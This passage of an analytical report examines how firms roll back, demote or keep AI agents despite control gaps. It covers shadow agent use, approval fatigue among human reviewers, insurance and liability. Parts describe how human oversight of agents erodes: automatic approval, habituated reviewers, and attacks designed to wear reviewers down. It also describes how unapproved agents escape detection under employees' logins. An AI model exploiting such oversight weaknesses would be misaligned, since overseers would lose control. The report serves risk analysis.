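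This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year, so the company must have restored freeway service after the first and withdrawn it again within months. A survey taken between the pauses would have found Waymo with full authority, and a count of the year's rollbacks would have found two, but neither would show that the company kept most of its service running throughout. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

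**Cruise**, General Motors' robotaxi company, did not recover after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then paused driverless operations nationwide.

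In 2024 Cruise returned some cars to the road with people at the wheel, which was a demotion, but it never resumed driverless passenger service. That December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and moved the work into driver-assistance features for its own cars. A safety incident and poor disclosure caused the first withdrawal, while the stated reasons for the final one were commercial. The demotion would count under Gartner's forecast, but the closure, 14 months after the crash, might not if the forecast's causal condition is read strictly.

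In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

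Klarna reversed its plan to rely so heavily on automation but kept the assistant, which went on answering customers without needing anyone's approval. No production incident or missing control prompted the change. Klarna would therefore probably not count toward Gartner's forecast, although it appears regularly in articles about companies that regret replacing people with AI.

### How many withdrawals last

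In three of these four cases, the system kept running in some form or its owner had a record of restoring systems it had suspended. The exception was Cruise, which had lost its permits. Two of the four owners are AI developers, who are unlikely to abandon their own products, so the proportion is weak evidence. Government agencies, by contrast, ended most of the documented systems for good, but the researchers were looking for cancellations and would have missed most brief pauses.

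Sinch's survey is better evidence about ordinary firms. In North America, 64% of the 824 organizations surveyed had live agents, and 63% of those deployers had rolled one back, so about 40% of the sample had rolled back an agent. Yet 97% of the whole sample planned to spend more on AI for customer communications in 2026. Even if the other 3% had all rolled back an agent, more than 90% of the organizations that had done so still planned to spend more.

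A firm can increase its spending and still retire a particular agent. Worldwide, 91% of organizations that had rolled back an agent had looked at or were looking at a new communications provider. The rollback may have made little difference, since 86% of all organizations had at least talked to other providers, though the organizations that rolled back an agent may have wanted a replacement. Sinch describes engineers diagnosing, rebuilding and redeploying agents after a rollback but doesn't say how often they succeed.

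The 62% figure also helps in interpreting the rollbacks. Sinch seems to have calculated its rollback rate among organizations with an agent in use at the time. If so, every organization that reported a rollback also had a live agent when it answered. The old agent had been restored, a replacement was running, or other agents had never stopped. The calculation would also exclude any organization that had switched off its only agent without replacing it, so it can't show that such organizations are rare.

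The evidence suggests that fewer than one in ten firms that roll back an agent stop using agents for that kind of work. The other proportions are closer to guesses. Perhaps 20% to 30% of rollbacks end with the firm permanently shutting down that agent and usually replacing it, and the remaining 60% to 75% are pauses, demotions or returns to an earlier version. These shares apply to customer-facing agents, which are the easiest to withdraw. For agents tied into finance or payroll, demotions are probably more common and permanent shutdowns less common.

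Gartner's forecast doesn't count pauses or changes of version, so whether it comes true depends partly on how many rollbacks are of those kinds. By January 2026, 46% of the organizations Sinch surveyed had rolled back an agent. For 40% of the organizations surveyed to meet Gartner's definition, 87% of those that reported a rollback would need to have demoted or decommissioned an agent, which is unlikely. The share needed falls as more firms deploy agents. Sinch's respondents expected 88% of organizations to have one by the end of 2026. If 74% of those eventually have a rollback, that will be 65% of all organizations, and only about 61% of the reported rollbacks would need to be demotions or decommissionings. But firms that deployed an agent late in 2026 will have had only a year for something to go wrong by the end of 2027.

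## Estimating how much use moves out of sight

When a firm demotes or switches off an agent, its work still has to get done. If employees give that work to personal agents, the firm will record a withdrawal even though agents are still in use. The rollback would still count toward Gartner's forecast, but this shadow use could make the rollback pointless or even harmful.

### What staff did when the official system got in the way

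Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied a large government agency after it installed an ERP system. Staff at first avoided the system as much as they could. As Alter (2014) recounts in *Theory of Workarounds*, many skipped the voluntary training, kept using paper forms and left data entry to a few "power users". Later they used the system in unintended ways to suit their needs. One user recorded credit card payments in a field meant for a statistical code, which would have looked like normal use to anyone counting logins. Similarly, if a firm cuts an agent back to giving advice, an employee could write a script that carries out its suggestions automatically, and the agent would be acting alone again.

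Other staff build a replacement. *Shadow Systems* (Behrens, 2009) describes Webfuse, which an academic at Central Queensland University created in 1996 to support teaching. Among other things, it sent students' final results to the university's ERP system and flagged errors. Without it, staff had to check the ERP system's reports line by line, and a single course could have 2,000 results. A manager responsible for the ERP system admitted that users could wait weeks, months or years for a response, and sometimes never got one.

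In August 2003 senior managers heard that Webfuse was showing inaccurate information and ordered parts of it shut down immediately. The support team complied. Senior academics protested, the report turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the managers revoked the order. Webfuse eventually came under threat when it was transferred to the IT division, which moved members of its support team to other projects.

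Behrens drew on 17 initial interviews at one university, and Boudreau and Robey studied one agency. Their work shows how people get around an official system, but it can't show how often they do.

### From a blocked route to a hidden one

In Alter's theory, people usually begin by seeing a need for a workaround because something in the official process keeps them from a goal. They think of alternatives and weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, including the chance that someone will notice. Then they choose one or give up the idea. Alter built the theory to fit published examples, so it explains workarounds better than it predicts them.

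Suppose a firm demotes the agent that pays its invoices, so each payment now waits for a busy approver, but keeps the same Friday deadline. To meet the deadline, an accountant could buy a personal agent for $20 a month and connect it to the payments system. The accountant would have little chance of being caught, because nobody checks what software is using the accountant's login.

The chance of discovery can determine whether the accountant uses the agent. Suppose the agent saves the accountant time worth $200 a week, costs $5 a week, and would cost the accountant $10,000 if discovered. With a 1% weekly chance of discovery, the expected cost is $105, so using the agent is worthwhile. At 2%, the expected cost rises to $205, which exceeds the benefit. Few people calculate so precisely, and some will obey the rule whatever the odds. Besides looking harder for shadow use, the firm could prevent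 it by extending the deadline, speeding up approvals or providing a better approved tool. Gartner's warning that over-restriction drives shadow development depends on the same reasoning.

One of Alter's examples has all four ingredients. An international hotel chain limited email attachments to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked social networks, which its sales and marketing staff needed to reach customers. Hotel staff secretly connected mobile devices to the faster network reserved for guests. One marketing manager paid for a private connection to use from home, with the tacit support of his immediate boss and the hotel's general manager.

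That support shows how people nearby can know about a workaround that headquarters can't see. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014), a study of two organizations, examines when managers accept a workaround because it may improve performance. A manager whose team must meet the same targets after a rollback has an obvious reason not to ask how the team is meeting them.

### How many workers admit to it

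Surveys suggest that unapproved use of AI is common. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study done with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and over half avoided revealing when they had used AI for their work.

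These answers cover a wide range of conduct. Pasting customer data into an approved chatbot can break a policy, and an employee may hide legal use to get more credit for the work. Only two in five employees said their organization had a policy on generative AI, so many of the rules they broke were probably general ones, such as those on confidential data. The survey also took place before most firms had any agents. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

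Among employees of organizations that use AI, the study found that stronger governance went with slightly less frequent use (a coefficient of −0.09), while a supportive strategy and culture went with more (0.23). The employees were answering university researchers rather than their bosses, so they had less reason to hide their use. This is some evidence that governance seems to reduce use slightly rather than merely hide it, although governance in this study meant measures such as monitoring and named responsibility, not bans.

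In a later survey that did ask about bans, 66% of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools, according to *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026). This figure isn't the share of use that survives a ban, because it could include people who used a banned chatbot only once, and it doesn't measure how many people would have used the tools if they had been allowed.

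IBM's annual study of data breaches counts incidents rather than admissions. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, says incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents. Either way, the figure doesn't apply to firms in general, because every organization in the study had been breached. *Shadow AI slipping past governance despite bigger budgets* (Tilo, 2026) cites other research in which one in five firms had had a security incident from shadow AI.

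The simplest explanation for IBM's increase is that employees used far more AI. Tighter rules are a weaker explanation, because the rules may have loosened. Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026*, notes that among organizations in the IBM study that enforce AI governance, the share requiring IT approval for new AI tools fell from 45% to 38%.

### Unapproved chatbots and unapproved agents

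Most of these figures combine unapproved chatbots and unapproved agents, which pose different risks. The main danger with a chatbot is that an employee gives it confidential data or believes a wrong answer. An agent can hold the employee's credentials and act by itself, so one mistake may change a customer's record or send a payment. It may also keep working after the employee has gone home. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, warns of agents that use employees' access to alter critical systems.

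Surveys have only begun to separate unapproved agents from other shadow AI. A 2026 study of insider risks by the Ponemon Institute, described in NetSec.News' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses*, uses a single category, shadow AI, for uploads to unapproved AI tools, AI notetakers, and AI browsers and agents that get around security controls. Gibson (2026), in *Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis*, reports a survey by the data-protection company Veeam in which 70% of organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said automated AI workflows were handling sensitive data "without full oversight". Many of those workflows could be approved but poorly supervised. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, covers a report by the security company Reco, but a count of tools doesn't show how many people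 use each one or whether it can act.

The most relevant figure is still the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 82% of organizations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. This figure counts organizations rather than employees, and a manager may have approved an agent that the security team did not know about. None of these surveys gives the share of employees who run an unapproved agent.

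That share has probably risen in 2026, because personal agents have become much easier to get. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, appealed first to people willing to install and configure it, but consumer agents need less skill. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Someone who already has a personal agent for shopping only has to connect a work account to use it for their job.

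ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, describes how these agents gain access. An employee may give an agent an access key, save a password in a browser the agent controls, or click "allow" when the agent asks to link to a cloud account. An agent that runs on the employee's computer, such as OpenClaw or Muse's Mac app, can read any files, notes and email that the computer can access.

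Companies have good reason to ban such agents from work accounts. *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) treats OpenClaw as a problem of privileged access, the kind firms usually reserve for administrators. *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026) argues that bans increase risk, but that depends on how many people keep using the banned tools and how much more dangerous their use becomes. There seems to be no published count of employees who kept using OpenClaw after their employer banned it.

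### When a ban increases the risk

Suppose a firm has 1,000 approved uses of agents, each carrying one unit of risk, and bans them all. Of these, 700 stop and 300 continue without approval. If each unapproved use is four times as risky, because nobody limits its permissions or watches it, the ban raises the total risk by 20%, from 1,000 units to 1,200.

In general, a ban multiplies the total risk by *s* × *m*, where *s* is the share of uses that continue and *m* is how many times riskier each becomes. The ban reduces risk only if *s* is below 1/*m*, which is 25% in this example.

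The fourfold increase is invented, and IBM's data offer only a partial check on it. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. If they made up 43% of breaches, the others averaged about $4.69 million, so breaches involving shadow AI cost about 15% more. With *m* at 1.15, a ban would reduce risk unless more than 87% of uses continued. But this compares only the cost of breaches that happened. If unapproved use were also three times as likely to cause a breach, *m* would be about 3.5 and the break-even share would be 29%.

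For some agents, *m* could even be below one. A company's official payment agent may be able to pay any supplier, while an accountant's personal agent can do only what that accountant's login permits. Moving the work to the personal agent removes the official controls but also reduces the damage one failure can do.

The share of people who keep using AI despite a ban may also understate how much use continues. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees with AI training were more likely than others to use AI carelessly or inappropriately (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after they accounted for how often people used it. Trained employees also used AI more. If the people who ignore a ban are the heaviest users, 30% of users could account for half the use.

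Demoting agents gives employees less reason to go around the rules than banning the agents does. Suppose the firm had required human approval instead of a ban, and that this halved the risk of each approved use and moved only 100 of the 1,000 uses out of sight. Total risk would be 900 × 0.5 + 100 × 4 = 850 units, a 15% reduction. Gartner's forecast includes demotions, so many of the rollbacks it predicts could reduce risk even if an outright ban would not.

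The kind of agent matters more than any of this. An employee can replace a banned email or spreadsheet assistant with a personal one, but can't do the same for an agent that answers the company's customer-service line. For assistants that do one person's work, a reasonable guess is that 20% to 50% of use continues after a ban with no approved replacement, which includes the break-even point of 25%. For agents that serve customers or run inside core systems, the share is probably below 5%. Most of the autonomous agents that firms officially deploy are probably the second kind, so the rollbacks Gartner predicts may push less than a tenth of the affected work out of sight.

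### Whether agents are too visible to hide

There is a good argument that even these guesses are too high. An employee can keep a private spreadsheet on a laptop for years without IT knowing, but an agent has to get into company systems to be useful, and each login, permission and change can leave a record. On this view, a firm can stop shadow agents by cutting off their access.

The argument is strongest for agents that link to cloud accounts through a consent screen, because an administrator can list those links and often block new ones. It is weaker for agents that use a saved password or run on the employee's own machine, because their actions appear under the employee's name. Their behavior can still reveal them, though. According to ClawBeat, Amazon blocked Muse for not identifying itself as a bot, so Amazon could evidently recognize it anyway.

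Few firms look that closely. According to Baker Donelson, only 46% of the organizations in IBM's study secured the non-human identities in their AI workflows, such as service accounts and access keys, and only 36% of those monitored how the identities behaved. That is about 17% of all the organizations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that these identities often have high privileges and are hard to inventory. An agent that uses a person's login would be even harder to find.

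Even a visible system may not be stopped. Webfuse needed access to the university's ERP system, and the IT division knew all about it, but it survived because staff depended on it and senior academics defended it. A firm that looks can find shadow agents more easily than spreadsheets, but some will survive discovery because a manager needs the work done.

### Traces in a firm's own records

A firm can estimate its own shadow use without waiting for better surveys. Several kinds of record would show it.

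| Record | What would suggest an unapproved agent |
|---|---|
| List of outside apps linked to work accounts | A personal agent with permission to send messages or change files |
| Access keys | A key that no approved agent uses, or one that stays active while its owner is on leave |
| Activity logs | One employee's account making changes too fast, or for too many hours, for a person |
| Software and network logs | Agent programs on work computers, or heavy traffic to AI services the firm doesn't provide |
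| Expense claims | Monthly subscriptions to agent services |
| Output after a ban | The same number of invoices processed with no extra staff or overtime |

*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed design for AI governance, would require every action by an agent to leave evidence that investigators can reconstruct later. If a firm manages this for its approved agents, automated-looking activity without such evidence stands out. That activity may still come from an ordinary script, which also works faster than a person. Steady output after a ban doesn't prove that people are still using the banned agent, since it may never have saved much time.

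These records miss an employee who runs an agent on a personal laptop and copies the results across by hand. To include such cases, the firm could ask each employee to toss a coin privately, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they use an unapproved agent. This protects employees because nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the firm can still estimate the overall rate. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who tossed tails, so about 20% of employees use an unapproved agent. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that estimate is about six points either way. If 40% of staff had used the approved agent before a ban, and few had used an unapproved one, up to half of those who used the approved agent may have switched to an unapproved one.

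## Estimating how much risk organizations accept

Many agents keep the same authority, with no rollback, even though the firm knows they lack a control they should have. Sometimes a manager openly decides to allow this, and sometimes people get used to the missing control.

### Signing for a gap, or drifting into it

Security standards let an organization run a system with a known weakness if someone takes responsibility for the risk. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, requires the owner of each risk to approve the plan for dealing with it and to accept whatever risk remains. Under the US government's risk management framework, a senior official must accept the risk of running a system before it goes into use. For example, a finance director might sign an exception for an agent that pays invoices. The exception would state that nobody yet checks changes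 to suppliers' bank details, limit the agent to $10,000 per payment, and end on March 31.

With drift, an organization accepts more risk without anyone formally approving it. For example, staff let an agent skip a check during a busy week, nothing goes wrong, and by the next quarter the agent skips it every week. Joshi and colleagues described financial agents that gained the authority of a high-risk system through small steps like these.

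Even when managers sign off on each risk, an organization can gradually come to accept more of it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of evidence of damage to the O-ring seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had designed the seals not to erode. When they found erosion after an early flight, they analyzed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and carried on. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, the damage seemed more normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Managers had formally reviewed each launch, including the one that killed Challenger's crew of seven. A firm that renews the invoice agent's exception every quarter could come to accept more risk in the same way. Vaughan's book explains how this happens but not how often,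 because it covers one organization and one disaster.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested part of this mechanism in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Those who knew of earlier near-misses were more willing to drive.

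Counting near-misses as successes can make an agent look much safer than it is. Suppose an agent tries to pay a fraudster three times in a year, and the bank blocks each payment. If the bank catches only three in four such payments, the chance that at least one would have gone through was 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, even though a manager could call this a year without losses.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers another explanation for why behavior differs from the rules. Organizations adopt some formal rules mainly because outsiders expect them. When these rules get in the way of the work, managers keep them on paper, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid inspecting too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It may explain why most of the companies in VentureBeat's survey that enforced permissions still let agents share credentials, although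 some may not have finished setting up their controls.

### Approving almost everything

How much risk a firm accepts also depends on the employees who supervise its agents. The best evidence comes from software development, which accounts for nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of this increase may come from users who wanted more automation from the start but took time to change the default.

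People who keep approval prompts on still approve most requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate from Anthropic. The approved requests may all have been harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported checking requests less thoroughly over the months. They approved familiar requests almost automatically, and a tight deadline could lead them to skip checking altogether. Earlier research on security warnings, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), also found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

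*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. Because the paper covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

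Approvals given out of fatigue can also become formal permission, because some proposed tools would use a person's past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking. If the person approved requests out of habit or to meet a deadline, the software would make those lapses permanent. Attackers could exploit fatigue too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

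Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to measure fatigue directly. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents for public software projects over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut back most on comments.

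The researchers think reflexive approval is the most likely explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall, and the agents' changes had not become smaller. But reviewers would also comment less and approve more if the agents' code had improved and they found fewer faults in it, and developers did update the agents during the study. A 42% approval rate is also far from automatic approval. A more convincing test would be to plant known faults in the code and check whether experienced reviewers missed more of them.

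### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users. Users seldom need to interrupt when they approve every action, but if they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that experienced users are changing how they supervise, not giving it up. In Gartner's terms, they are moving the agent from Level 3 to Level 4, which is reasonable if they watch it closely enough.

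The interruptions are weaker evidence of close watching than they appear. The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. It also reports that in 32% of cases users interrupted to correct the agent or add missing technical information, and in 17% because the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. Others stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. Their turns may also be longer, which would give them more chances to interrupt even if they watch no more closely.

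Results are a better test, and they give Anthropic's view some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It can be sensible to supervise an agent less as it improves. However, a higher success rate is little evidence about the risk of rare, serious damage, and few firms have staff who know the agent as well as Anthropic's do.

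Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), partly because people can't easily approve each step of a long job. Claude classified the actions, often without information showing whether they were real or part of a test.

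Habits formed with coding agents may not carry over to other work. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, so letting an agent run and fixing its mistakes afterward takes little effort. The same approach is riskier for an agent that sends payments or confidential files.

### When autonomy pays despite the risk

A firm may also accept a gap because it makes money by doing so. Suppose it has to choose between letting an agent act alone and demoting it. Keeping the agent autonomous pays on average if

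*B* > *p* × *L* × *s*

where *B* is the extra benefit of autonomy per year, *p* is the extra probability of an incident that year, *L* is the total loss from an incident, and *s* is the share of that loss the firm bears.

Suppose an agent's autonomy is worth $2 million a year to a firm but carries a 10% annual chance of an incident that would cost $30 million. The expected loss is $3 million a year, so autonomy does more harm than good. But a firm that bears half the loss counts only $1.5 million of it and keeps the agent autonomous. The firm gains $500,000 a year on average, while customers, suppliers and others lose $1.5 million. It would demote the agent only if it bore more than two-thirds of the loss.

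The same agent can be worth keeping or demoting under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the firm counts per year | Choice that pays |
|---|---|---|
| The firm bears the whole loss | 10% × $30 million = $3 million | Demote |
| It bears half | 10% × $15 million = $1.5 million | Keep autonomous |
| It bears half, but an existing policy pays all except the first $3 million, at no extra premium | 10% × $3 million = $0.3 million | Keep autonomous |
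| It bears half and insures all of it at a price that reflects the agent's risk | A premium of about $2.1 million | Demote |
| The law makes it bear 80% | 10% × $24 million = $2.4 million | Demote |
| It bears half but has only $8 million to lose | 10% × $8 million = $0.8 million | Keep autonomous |

An incident can show that the firm's estimate of *p* was too low. If the firm that bears half the loss now thinks the annual probability is 20%, it expects to lose $3 million a year and should no longer leave the agent as it is. But suppose a new check costs $300,000 a year and lowers the probability to 5%. The expected loss falls to $750,000 a year, and even after the cost of the check, autonomy is worth $950,000 a year more than demotion. When a cheap fix exists, an incident is therefore more likely to lead to repair than to the rollback Gartner predicts.

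The manager who decides may bear even less of the loss than the firm does. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on how much an agent sells benefits from its autonomy every month, but may have changed jobs before anything goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit from its output. Managers can also keep an agent that is losing the firm money, even when the rule advises stopping, because they have already committed to it (escalation of commitment).

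### How insurance changes the calculation

Many ordinary business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may pay for an agent's mistakes even though the insurer never priced that risk. The industry calls this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in such policies as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if firms doubt their existing cover, though the co-authors include people from large insurers and universities.

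Silent cover encourages firms to accept risk because their premiums stay the same when they give an agent more authority. Economists call the resulting loss of caution moral hazard. Insurers may not notice it. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately.

Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) explains that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of claims at once, for example when a badly adjusted vision system passes an entire production run of faulty goods.

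The wording defines generative AI broadly enough to include most agents. But the exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation in advertising, so they make little difference to a firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier. Berkley, a US insurer, has a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and officers or professional errors. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it applies to the use or development of AI and even to a firm's own AI policies and procedures. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers were moving from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely.

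Nobody seems to know how many firms have lost insurance cover. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, covers forms that insurers filed with state regulators up to April 21. Seven insurers filed over 60% of the generative AI exclusions, and regulators had approved about 41% of the exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%. Trout and colleagues give an approval rate of over 80%, perhaps because regulators had decided more cases by the time of their count. An insurer can keep an approved form in reserve or apply it only to its riskiest customers, so approval rates don't show how many firms have lost cover. In July an executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

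In the example, losing silent cover raises the firm's expected cost from $0.3 million to $1.5 million, still less than the benefit of autonomy. With the same benefit and loss, an exclusion would change the decision only for agents whose annual chance of an incident is between 13% and 67%, and only if the firm knew about the exclusion. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to underwriters, said that most companies that have lost cover don't know it. Those companies will go on taking risks as if they were insured.

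A small market for AI-specific insurance is developing. In January, Armilla AI (2026) raised the limit on its policy, which covers autonomous agents, to $25 million per organization. Trout and colleagues found limits of up to $50 million elsewhere but describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reported that an earlier Armilla policy for chatbot errors would pay only if the chatbot performed far below expectations. That policy might therefore not cover errors by a chatbot that had always been mediocre.

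Some of these insurers link the price to an agent's controls. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC would test agents by trying to make them fail and would charge less for safer ones. A startup called Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Trout and colleagues suggest setting the premium by adjusting the expected loss for the system's design, the industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once, then dividing by one minus the insurer's profit margin. The firm's half of the example loss has an expected cost of $1.5 million. If the insurer adds 10% for simultaneous losses and wants a 20% margin, the premium is $1.5 million × 1.1 / 0.8, or about $2.1 million. A large firm could save money by going uninsured and keeping the agent autonomous. A smaller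 firm that couldn't survive a $15 million loss would have reason to demote the agent or add controls that halve both the risk and the premium.

### How liability changes it

The law helps determine how much of the loss a firm bears. Rosanes reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website. Gartner likewise assumes that an organization remains accountable for what its autonomous agents do. If courts apply this principle consistently and victims sue, firms will bear more of the loss and have more reason to demote risky agents.

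The firm can often dispute the bill or pass part of it to someone else. It may blame the agent's developer, who may reply that the firm configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that some vendors also promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers. Few firms seem to have faced claims so far. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. Their agents may have done little harm, or the victims may have settled quietly or never found out. A manager who relies on this record will expect to bear only a small share of any loss.

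Greater liability could also discourage firms from recording the risks they accept. Trout and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits leads firms to hide findings from incident investigations, because they could be evidence of negligence. A signed risk acceptance could also be evidence of negligence, since it proves that the firm knew about the gap. A cautious lawyer might advise against writing one, which would leave the firm running the same risk with no named owner or expiry date.

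### How many firms carry on

Surveys suggest that most firms with agents knowingly accept some gap in their controls. In the Economist Enterprise survey of organizations with live agents, only 30% had fully tested ways to undo an agent's harmful actions. The other 70% or so were running agents even though their own executives could identify this control as missing or incomplete. Some of those agents may have had too little authority to need it.

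Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. This is compatible with the other result, since a firm can delay its next agent while still running an existing one with a known gap. Other firms may not believe they are accepting much risk. In Sinch's survey, 50% of respondents were very confident they were ready to run autonomous customer-facing agents at scale, and another 40% were somewhat confident.

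Perhaps 60% to 80% of firms that know of a significant gap leave the agent's authority unchanged as long as nothing has gone wrong. After a production incident that the firm blames on the gap, probably far fewer, perhaps 15% to 30%, neither close the gap nor roll back the agent. Auditors surveyed by Keil and colleagues estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate, but an agent is usually easier to repair or restrict than a large project is to redirect. Sinch found that 74% of deployers had rolled back an agent at least once, which also suggests that most firms act when a failure reaches customers, even if they leave similar gaps in other agents.

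Some firms that demote an agent will still accept most of the risk. If an approver catches 90% of the dangerous requests they read carefully, but reads only one request in four that way, they will stop about 22% of the dangerous actions. The expected loss in the example then falls only from $3 million to about $2.3 million a year.

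## Adjusting the comparison for agents and putting the forecast into numbers

The history of enterprise systems suggests that organizations seldom switch off a live system they depend on. Some kinds of rollback are much easier with agents than with those systems, and others are harder.

### How agents differ from enterprise systems

A firm can cut an agent's authority by changing its permissions, which may take an administrator a few minutes. Birmingham City Council could not do this with its finance system. To rely less on the software, it had to pay staff to correct the accounts by hand. This difference makes demotion more likely, and it probably matters more than any other because the mildest kind of withdrawal costs a firm almost nothing.

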